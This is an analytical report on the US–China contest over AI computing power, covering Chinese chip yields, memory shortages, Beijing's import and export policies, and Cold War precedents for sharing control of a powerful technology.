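A foundry gets nearly three times as many working chips from a wafer if it makes each chip from two 400-square-millimetre dies instead of one 800-square-millimetre die. Each chip contains the same amount of silicon, but a flaw ruins only half as much of it. Huawei might therefore accept the extra work of joining smaller dies.

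SMIC's yields are uncertain. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, of 26% for SMIC's 7-nanometre chips and 90% for TSMC's. In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* predicted that low yields would make SMIC's newest process unsuitable for data-centre chips. Yet SMIC is now making one version of the Ascend 950 on that process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. TechInsights seems to have been wrong about whether SMIC could make such chips on that process, but it may still be right that making them this way is expensive.

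China could make a lot of AI chips, even with poor yields, if it gave them enough factory capacity. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) estimates that SMIC and Huawei could make the logic dies, which do the calculations, for about 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 under its most pessimistic yields and with a quarter of their 7-nanometre capacity. If half the capacity went to AI chips and half the dies worked, the two companies could make enough dies for more than 6 million chips. TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity for chips of this kind or better, but it also makes chips for the rest of the world's phones and computers.

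China's reported target for advanced chip production is far higher than Morgan Stanley's forecast. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that China wants to go from fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month to 100,000 within one or two years. Morgan Stanley expects only about 42,000 a month in 2028 and 50,000 in 2030, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI*, even though the bank also counts less advanced chips. China's second-largest foundry, Hua Hong, has reportedly begun 7-nanometre production too, but heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reports only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

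All these plans need foreign machines. China imported roughly 90 immersion lithography systems, the best deep ultraviolet kind, in each of 2024 and 2025. Nick Brown, who wants to ban the sales, says in ChinaTalk's interview *The Lithography Lever* that if China keeps buying at that rate, it could come close to matching the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade, or even match it. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing restricted machines already in China. Without servicing, those machines would gradually wear out. Rhodium Group warns that Beijing could retaliate by withholding minerals that toolmakers need.

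China is trying to build its own lithography machines. In July, a report that a state-backed company was starting to mass-produce them sent ASML's shares down, according to Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage*. The machines may not match ASML's best, though, and Epoch doesn't expect China to make the most advanced kind until after 2030. The 2,850% rise in Chinese chipmakers' first-half profits, which Semafor also cites, is weaker evidence than it looks because a worldwide shortage has pushed up the price of memory.

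### Memory is the tightest limit for now

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make about 85% of it, and the American company Micron is the only other large supplier. Before the United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

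The shortage already affects Huawei's production. About half of its 1.5 million chips for 2026 are a version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory, which is better suited to processing a prompt than to generating the answer. Another 430,000 are older chips with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Epoch expects only about 240,000 to contain Chinese HBM.

The main Chinese supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). It has begun making HBM3, which South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only 20% of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. Raising that share to 40% would double its supply without a new factory, so Chinese output could grow faster than plans for new factories suggest. CXMT has also reportedly begun small-scale production of the newer HBM3E, which T-Head and Cambricon are evaluating, according to CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body.

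Epoch estimates that Huawei, if limited to Chinese HBM, would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China supplied to Huawei would raise that share to only about 11%. Under optimistic assumptions about new memory factories, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

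More memory won't solve the whole problem, because Huawei's logic chips are also falling further behind Nvidia's. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, counting only the memory Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7 times to about 9 times over the same period.

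### Packaging and software

Packaging is one of China's strengths. Companies such as JCET have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and US controls don't cover many of the packaging tools. Huawei hopes to make up for SMIC's weakness by stacking one logic die on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its first stacked AI chip is due in 2030. Yield is again the difficulty, because both dies have to work. In Epoch's example, about half of two-die stacks would work with small phone dies, but only about 1% would work with 800-square-millimetre dies. These figures don't count any damage from joining the dies. Testing the dies before stacking would help, but large working dies would still be scarce. Nvidia is expected to stack better dies in 2028.

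Software may be easier to improve. The most demanding users have spent years refining Nvidia's CUDA, the programming tools that developers use to run work on its chips. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. But Chinese laboratories now have a strong reason to help Huawei find and fix CANN's faults, and they could do so faster than SMIC can get better machines.

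Running finished models on Chinese chips is already practical. DeepSeek's V4 has run on Huawei's systems since its release in April. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst quoted by Tao, says Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can handle many such tasks. Training models is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly.

### Can many weak chips replace a few strong ones?

Huawei tries to make up for its slower chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia links 72 chips in one rack so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei plans a "SuperPoD" of 8,192 Ascend 950s, which on paper can do as much 4-bit arithmetic as about 1,200 Nvidia B300s.

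Huawei can't give so many chips equally fast connections. It puts 64 in a rack, links 16 racks into a group of 1,024, and joins eight groups. Neighbouring chips exchange data quickly, but traffic between distant ones shares links that may be congested, so the system works well if programmers can keep most traffic local. Huawei hasn't published measurements of the whole system's speed. Huawei also plans clusters of up to 100,000 chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

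Using more chips also takes more electricity. Rhodium Group says Huawei's 384-chip system of 910Cs needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's 72-chip system to do the same computing. China should have enough electricity at home for 280 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. With less efficient Chinese chips, these could do as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, which would still be ample to match total US computing. The extra electricity is a bigger drawback for foreign customers, but they can't buy many of the chips anyway. Eric Xu of Huawei says the company can't even meet Chinese demand.

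More parts also mean more breakdowns. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a system of 8,192 chips would have four or five failures a day, while one of 1,200 would have about two every three days. Developers save their progress so they can restart, but each interruption wastes time on every chip involved. The optical links that Huawei needs between racks can fail too.

### What would DeepSeek's V5 show?

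DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that DeepSeek is now training V5 on Ascend chips. They said that if DeepSeek succeeds using mainly Huawei's hardware, it would show that Chinese chips can handle large-scale frontier training.

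How much V5 would show depends on what "mainly" means. Chinese laboratories have relied on Nvidia especially for the early stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. If DeepSeek did that stage on Nvidia chips and only the later refinement on Huawei's, V5 would be much weaker evidence. The number of chips and the length of training would also matter, since a good model that took three times as long to train would still leave DeepSeek behind. If V5 were delayed, outsiders might not know whether the chips, the software or DeepSeek's own design had caused it.

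Even a complete success would be little evidence of how many chips China can make. DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version with faster memory, in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. That is half the number of 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei has already installed many of its chips at another site in the region, in Horinger County, but the Journal reports that that site has only about 7% of the computing power of the largest American data centre.

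### Rhodium's two scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group estimated in December how US policy and Chinese chip production together would change the balance of computing power between the two countries. In the transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, Washington enforces the November limits on renting abroad, stops smuggling and withdraws H200 licences. The table compares the computing power installed in the United States with the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

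| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium estimates that the 2027 ratio in the second row would be 6 to 1 without the strict measures, so enforcement would double the gap within about a year. By 2030, the growth of China's own chip production would affect the gap about as much as US policy. For every 100 units of US compute, China would have 6 under strict policy if its production grew slowly and 20 if it grew quickly. Under transactional policy, it would have 20 and 33. Either faster production growth or a switch from strict to transactional policy would give China 13 or 14 more units.

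Epoch's figures make the fast-growth case look hard to achieve. Nvidia alone might make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Huawei would make at most 18 million in 2030, even with many new memory factories. China would need large contributions from its other chipmakers, or much slower American growth, to reach 5 to 1 without American chips.

Estimates of today's ratio also vary. 80,000 Hours gives 16 to 1, far above Rhodium's ratios for 2027 without strict enforcement, while the interviewers in ChinaTalk put the American advantage at ten to one or more. The differences between Rhodium's scenarios are therefore more informative than any single ratio. Rhodium expects something between the two policies, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers keep changing.

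### What the ratios mean for parity

A large gap in compute produces a much smaller gap in model quality. The Institute for Progress estimates that 16 times as much training compute gives a 13-month lead, which distillation cuts by about half. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months without distillation. The table applies this rate to Rhodium's ratios, but it is only a rough guide because Rhodium counts all compute, not just training compute.

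| US compute for each Chinese unit | Lead in months, without distillation | Lead in months, with distillation | US copies of a model for each Chinese copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 17 | 13 | 7 | 17 |

Better algorithms can close some of the gap. An improvement that halved the compute needed for training would gain China about three months if only Chinese laboratories had it. But they publish much of their work, so American laboratories can use the same improvement on more chips. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, says that reaching a given level of capability takes less and less compute over time, while advancing the frontier takes more and more. Better algorithms are therefore more likely to help China match what American models can already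 do than to put it ahead.

The last column is harder to change, and stealing or sharing the weights doesn't help. ChinaTalk points out that the November rule is strict enough to cover large foreign data centres that only run models. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China steals American research secrets and finished models but never fully catches up, because it has too little compute.

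Better algorithms can also reduce the computing power needed to run models, but both countries can use them. China is somewhat less far behind in how fast its chips can read their memory, which matters a great deal for generating answers. Epoch expects Nvidia's 2028 output to have 32 times the total memory bandwidth of what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM, compared with about 100 times the arithmetic capacity. Even so, Chinese developers have to divide their chips between training new models and serving the more than 700 million people in China who had used generative AI by June.

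A country can copy a model's weights in hours, but Huawei, at its 2026 rate of production, would take 26 years to make as much compute as Nvidia makes in 2026.

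## How do Beijing's own policies affect its AI developers?

China's shortage of computing power is partly its own government's choice. In November 2026, companies were storing about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Those chips had roughly two-thirds of the computing power of all the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

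The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and may be too high. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that by May Washington had approved sales of 272,000 chips to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. It may have approved more since then, or for other buyers. But even 300,000 chips would be a lot to leave unused during a shortage.

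### Keeping Nvidia's chips out

Beijing was discouraging companies from buying Nvidia chips before Washington allowed sales of the H200. In August 2025 it told companies to stop buying the weaker H20, citing security concerns, which left about 700,000 chips without buyers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Banker's *Китай започва митническа акция срещу AI чиповете на Nvidia* (2025) reports that by October, regulators had instructed ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering and testing Nvidia chips, and customs teams were searching shipments at the main ports.

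When Washington cleared Nvidia's H200 chip for export to China in January 2026, Chinese customs told shipping agents that it couldn't enter the country. Officials also told technology companies to buy it only if necessary. TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026) quotes a source who called this "basically a ban for now". Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million of the chips by then.

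The government relented a little in July. Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?* that it planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers of foreign chips, which analysts saw as temporary relief for training frontier models. Buyers would have to explain why Chinese chips couldn't meet their needs. The total might be under 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference.

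ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips in August. Each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but most of it had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Much of it went to Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run so many chips, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out. By November, several large internet companies had each brought in about 10,000.

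Server prices roughly indicate how much the shortage costs developers. In late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. A cluster of 10,000 H200s needs 1,250 such servers, so it would cost about $1.1 billion instead of $375 million. These prices come from one person who knows the unofficial market. Beijing isn't responsible for the whole increase, because demand has also grown and memory has become more expensive everywhere.

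### What does Beijing expect to gain?

Beijing hasn't explained the block, but it most likely wants Chinese chipmakers to have customers who can't leave. Those customers would pay for new factories and find the faults in Huawei's software, and Washington would have less to threaten them with. This argument looks stronger than it did in January because, under the November rule on renting chips abroad, companies that had built their research around rented Nvidia chips may now lose them.

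Burnham (2025), in *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength*, suggests that Beijing also gained diplomatically. He thinks Washington offered the chips because it feared trade disruption, so Beijing gained leverage from an offer it didn't want.

A weakness of the commercial argument is that Huawei already can't meet Chinese demand. A laboratory that gives up 1,000 H200s can't replace them with 1,000 more Ascends, so it does less research. The block helps Huawei now only if customers would otherwise cancel orders or delay rewriting their software. It could matter more in a few years, when new factories will need buyers. Investors may also be more willing to fund those factories if they believe Nvidia won't be allowed back.

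Beijing may also have waited too long to change its mind. On 17 November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips such as the H200 to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter. Nvidia gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. China can still let in the chips stored in Hong Kong, but it may not be able to get more.

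### Do reviews and content rules slow frontier work?

China reviews the content of AI services before the public can use them, and their answers must fit "core socialist values", as ABC Color's *China advierte de riesgos de seguridad en Claude Code* (2026) notes. MacCarthy thinks officials could easily extend these reviews to dangerous capabilities such as hacking.

A government review can delay a model's release without delaying research. If the review takes a month, the model looks a month further behind when analysts compare release dates, but its developers can spend that month working on the next one. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public and exempt models that a company uses only for research, so a laboratory can train any model and use it internally while it waits for approval.

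No one seems to have publicly measured how long reviews delay frontier models. Indirect evidence suggests that reviews matter much less than access to chips. Moonshot released Kimi K3 only about five weeks after Anthropic launched Fable 5, and reports attribute this autumn's delays at Tencent, Z.ai and Moonshot to a lack of computing power. However, Chinese companies can complain about American export controls much more safely than about their own regulators, so the lack of complaints about reviews is weak evidence. Content rules also take up staff time and may make developers avoid useful training data.

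### The warning about Claude Code

On 8 July 2026, a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The tool could send a user's location and identity markers to Anthropic without consent. An Anthropic engineer said the feature was an experiment begun in March to catch unauthorised resellers and prevent distillation, and that the company was removing it.

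The Chinese authorities' published warning advised users of Anthropic's AI coding tool to uninstall versions containing an alleged backdoor or upgrade to one without it, as quoted in CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool* lists the affected versions as 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. MacCarthy describes the authorities as telling Chinese users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models, which is broader than the published advice. Alibaba also went further than that advice and banned its employees from using the tool from 10 July.

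Anthropic doesn't allow Chinese companies to use Claude, but Beijing had tolerated access through foreign proxies. ByteDance and the payments company Ant used Claude through cloud services, Singapore subsidiaries or private networks that hide a user's location, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*. If Beijing stopped tolerating this, Chinese engineers would lose a good programming assistant, and their employers would lose a source of answers for training their own models. Anthropic is also trying to end this access, so it would be hard to tell how much of the damage came from Beijing's decision.

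### Will China close its best models to foreigners?

In July, Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* relayed a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to AI models. The limits might cover open-weight models as well as closed ones. Officials also suggested treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences.

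On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would require a licence to export the weights, source code or design of any model that meets one of three tests. The second test refers to parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) looked at which Chinese models would be affected.

| Test | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
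|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | None known; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| In the world's top ten on performance, use, safety or some other measure | Depends on the ranking |

Developers will probably meet the second test often. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

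But the draft would not ban open models. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports might get automatic approval, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps and online services. It isn't clear how officials would treat the first release of a new model's weights. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish before the rules become final. Exporters already have to register, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the controls themselves as a proposal.

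One provision could worsen the chip shortage by treating the running of a restricted model on infrastructure abroad as an export. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe to replace what it may lose under the US rule, and it might need Beijing's permission to run its next unpublished model there. The ministry has suggested automatic approval for overseas data centres that Chinese companies build and run, which would suit Alibaba better than a laboratory that rents computing power.

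The ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment gives a similar explanation in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. He expects some Chinese models to become dangerous, which would put Beijing in the position Washington was in with Mythos. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that the government has long had the power to stop open releases, so allowing them showed it wasn't very worried. The October draft suggests it is now more worried, but not enough to give up the foreign users that open models attract.

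### Money and people

The October registration rule also applies when a foreigner takes control of Chinese AI technology. ChinaTalk links this to the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities reviewed the sale and had it reversed. In June 2026, Beijing tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data, and the July talks covered stricter limits on who may invest in AI start-ups. Foreign investors will pay less for a share in a company if they can't be sure of selling it.

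There is less evidence about researchers' travel. In early 2025 the authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States, but it's unclear how many people this affected or whether it delayed any research. A Shanghai investor quoted by Hindustan Times worries that China's best engineers might change jobs or emigrate if they don't have enough chips to work with. Stopping them from travelling might keep them in China, but it wouldn't give them the chips they need to train models.

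Beijing's policies, like the US restrictions, are hardest on smaller laboratories, which depend on investors. Alibaba can fund research from online shopping, Tencent from games and ByteDance from advertising, and all three get priority for the best Chinese chips. A smaller laboratory with enough cash for 18 months has three chances to impress investors if it releases a model every six months, but only one if each model takes a year. If that model disappoints, the laboratory may not be able to pay for the chips to train another.

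When a Chinese developer releases a model openly, other companies can sell access to it without paying the developer. But those companies also run the model on their own chips, so it can reach millions of foreign customers whom a developer short of computing power couldn't easily serve itself. If Beijing pushed the smaller laboratories to keep their best models closed, they could charge more but would need many more chips to serve the same users.

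### What works in China's favour

Chinese developers have large advantages too. China should have plenty of electricity for data centres, even with Huawei's less efficient chips. It has many good engineers, and Hindustan Times points out that laboratories such as DeepSeek have trained powerful models with a fraction of the computing power American companies use. The state also pays for things private investors might not, and in 2024 it set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

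Hundreds of millions of Chinese people use generative AI, which brings in revenue and shows developers what their models get wrong. But serving them takes chips away from training, which is reportedly why DeepSeek put limits on its chatbot. More electricity and more users do little for frontier research until developers have more chips.

### Is Beijing trying to match the best American models?

China's official plans emphasize different goals. The national AI plan of 2017 aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is hard to do while trailing another country. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about use, and aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A country could meet those targets with six-month-old models if they were cheap.

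The H200 block fits the second plan better. If Beijing's priority were matching American models, it would presumably have let the chips in as soon as Washington allowed it, since they are most useful for training. Delaney also notes that some influential people in China doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. To them, a chip industry that Washington can't cut off would be well worth a few months' delay.

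However, Beijing's decisions since July suggest that it does care about the frontier. It allowed in some H200 chips specifically for training, and its draft export rules treat the most capable models as assets worth protecting. Mythos may have changed some minds. Chinese officials reportedly fear that the United States could use it to find flaws in Chinese software, and Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, wants China to build an equivalent, which would take more than cheap, widely used models.

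The companies also have their own aims. When Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Fable in early 2027, Z.ai's head, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long". Tang needs to attract investors, so his confidence is weak evidence of what Xi wants.

The two aims can coexist, but the H200 decisions suggest that Beijing puts independence from American suppliers ahead of having frontier models. It let in enough chips to help its best developers, but far fewer than they wanted, and kept most of the market for Huawei. Its priorities could change if the gap grew or another model like Mythos frightened it, and the chips in Hong Kong would let it act quickly.

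## Would the governments and firms agree to equalise?

Twice during the Cold War, the United States offered to share control of a powerful new technology with the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders rejected both offers, for reasons Chinese leaders could easily repeat about AI.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet bomb

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect every country. No great power could use its veto to protect a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working.

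The Soviet Union wanted countries to destroy their bombs first and settle the details of inspection later. Under Baruch's timetable, it would have revealed its uranium deposits and factories early on, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the Americans would have had the bombs and a list of Soviet targets. Soviet officials also expected Western countries to outvote them in the new authority. But Stalin was already trying to build his own bomb, so a fairer timetable might not have persuaded him.

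A pacing agreement that sent inspectors into Chinese laboratories while the United States stayed ahead would have a similar weakness. The leader in AI could show good faith more quickly, by sending a copy of its best model on the first day and keeping the original. But it could never take the copy back, and Baruch put the American concessions last to avoid that kind of risk.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, closely copying an American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on. Historians usually estimate that spying saved it one or two years. Weeks before the test, the CIA had considered mid-1953 the most likely date. So Stalin's alternative to the American plan was much better than Washington realised when he rejected it. China may also see little need for a deal if it expects to catch up through distillation, theft or its own research. But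 China would still need chips to use stolen weights, just as Stalin still needed uranium, which was scarce, to build a bomb from stolen drawings.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. He later said repeatedly that the United States would share the shield, so that the Soviet Union needn't fear an attack from behind it. At their 1986 summit in Reykjavik, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said he couldn't take the idea seriously, because the United States wouldn't even share milking machines.

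A government's promise to share its best future technology is hard to believe when it restricts much more ordinary technology today. Chinese companies still need a licence to buy an H100, a chip from 2022, so a promise to share superintelligence would sound as unlikely to them as Reagan's offer to share his missile shield did to the Soviets. Reagan could only make a promise, because the shield didn't exist. Washington could hand over a working model now, which would be much more convincing. But sharing either technology could be risky. A country that knows how a shield works can look for ways through it, and one that has a model's weights can privately search for ways to trick other copies of the model.

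Reagan and Gorbachev had more success with limits. Their 1987 treaty eliminated both countries' intermediate-range missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, so governments can apparently accept unequal cuts if they end up equal.

### Washington wants safeguards and a lead

President Trump doesn't want to equalise. After his September summit with President Xi in Washington, he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him as putting the American lead at a year or more, possibly two. That is at least twice as long as most measurements suggest, and a president who overestimates the lead will see less reason to bargain over it.

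Trump has moved further on AI safety than on sharing the technology. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, he announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he also said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against cyberattacks using Chinese models.

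Congress is unlikely to be more generous. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes Democrats as poised to take control of both chambers after the November elections, and expects further export controls and investigations of Nvidia. It also describes accusations of Chinese spying involving the company, which it says China's foreign ministry called groundless. Such accusations, true or not, would make it harder for any politician to defend selling chips to China.

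Some Democrats want to slow American companies. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A pause would shrink the American lead if China didn't join it, but she was worried about the laboratories themselves. The new Congress could therefore become more willing to restrain American developers but no more willing to help Chinese ones.

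Congress can also stop a president from keeping a promise to share. Roosevelt had agreed with Churchill that atomic cooperation would continue after the war, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 largely ended it, even though British scientists had helped to build the bomb. Most members of Congress hadn't known about the agreement. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb. China would have even more reason than Britain to doubt such a promise.

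### What would US law allow?

US law doesn't completely forbid sharing a model with China. The Commerce Department chose not to enforce its general rule on exporting weights, but it can restrict any particular model with a private letter to the developer, as it did with Fable 5 in June. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* explains that such controls can apply to foreigners inside the United States, because giving them controlled technology counts as a "deemed export" and may need a licence. If Commerce applied this rule strictly to a joint laboratory, Chinese researchers might need licences to work in the laboratory's California office. A president who supported the laboratory could grant those licences, but a successor could withdraw them.

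Chips may soon be harder to share than models. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in January. The bill would give Congress 30 days to review and potentially block any licence to sell advanced AI chips to an adversary, and would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences for chips more powerful than the H200. If this became law, the United States couldn't equalise compute by exporting its best chips. It could still lend China time on chips in American data centres, but it could end that access at any moment.

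Investment rules are another obstacle. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 barred Americans from entering joint ventures with Chinese companies to develop AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Merging OpenAI and DeepSeek would therefore need an exemption or a new law. These rules could be changed, but an administration would have to spend years defending a policy that neither party now supports.

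### Why doesn't Beijing trust an American offer?

China and the United States want different things from their talks. Before the September summit, Washington wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks, distillation and how laboratories could share information about threats. Beijing's clearest request was for looser export controls, including on high-bandwidth memory. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a blog post that draws on reports by Nikkei and Reuters, presents this as a sign of American weakness. But it also suggests a trade in which China would get some of the hardware it lacks in return for limits on how it uses AI.

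Chinese experts such as Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, suspect that the United States wants to manage AI risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes him alongside the argument that nuclear talks between China, Russia and the United States would be unfair while China's arsenal is so much smaller. China won't negotiate nuclear limits while it is behind, and it may not want to negotiate AI limits from that position either.

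The Cold War is also a less attractive model for China than for the United States. Mark Beall met Communist Party advisers and heads of AI laboratories in Beijing, and told one of them that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build up nuclear coordination. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he recalls that the person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Arms control didn't cause the Soviet collapse, but someone who associates the two will be wary of an American invitation to repeat the process.

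American sceptics suspect the opposite. The defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up. If Americans think a slowdown is a trick to help China catch up and Chinese officials think it's a trick to keep China behind, both governments can refuse a deal that would make them safer.

Beijing may care less about the most ambitious uses of AI than Washington assumes. Chan told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers were aiming to put AI to practical use, not to build artificial general intelligence. They might then give up little by accepting a ban on full recursive self-improvement, especially if it came with more chips for running ordinary models. But officials who don't expect such self-improvement also have less reason to make concessions for a ban.

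### What would companies have to give up?

American AI leaders now call for caution much more readily than for sharing technology with rivals. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might lose control of superintelligence and wrote that researchers must leave the "default path". A company can support such a change without showing a competitor how its models work. No leading American developer seems to have offered its best model to a Chinese developer.

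A joint laboratory would require far more, since OpenAI would have to teach DeepSeek's staff its training methods while Anthropic and Google kept theirs secret. OpenAI's shareholders would expect payment for what it gave away, and if the US government seized the company's property, the Constitution would require compensation. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't given American evaluators all the access they promised, and would presumably be much more reluctant to admit Chinese researchers.

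Handing over the weights would also give thieves another place to steal them from and leave the developer liable for a model it no longer controlled. If someone used the model to shut down a hospital, victims might sue the developer even though it could not have stopped the attack. An unlicensed transfer could also lead to prosecution under export law.

Governments could solve the liability problem. In 1957, Congress limited what nuclear power companies would have to pay after an accident, because private insurers wouldn't cover the full risk. A similar limit could protect an AI developer that shared a model under a treaty, though it wouldn't address the developer's objection to losing its secrets.

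Chinese developers might welcome access to American compute, but they couldn't agree to a merger on their own either. Beijing stopped Meta from buying Manus, and its draft export rules would require a licence to transfer the weights or design of the most capable models.

### What have the leaders agreed?

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI and warn each other of danger, but they have not agreed to share capability. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) describes the modest precedent they began from, a November 2024 agreement between Presidents Xi and Biden that a human, not an AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

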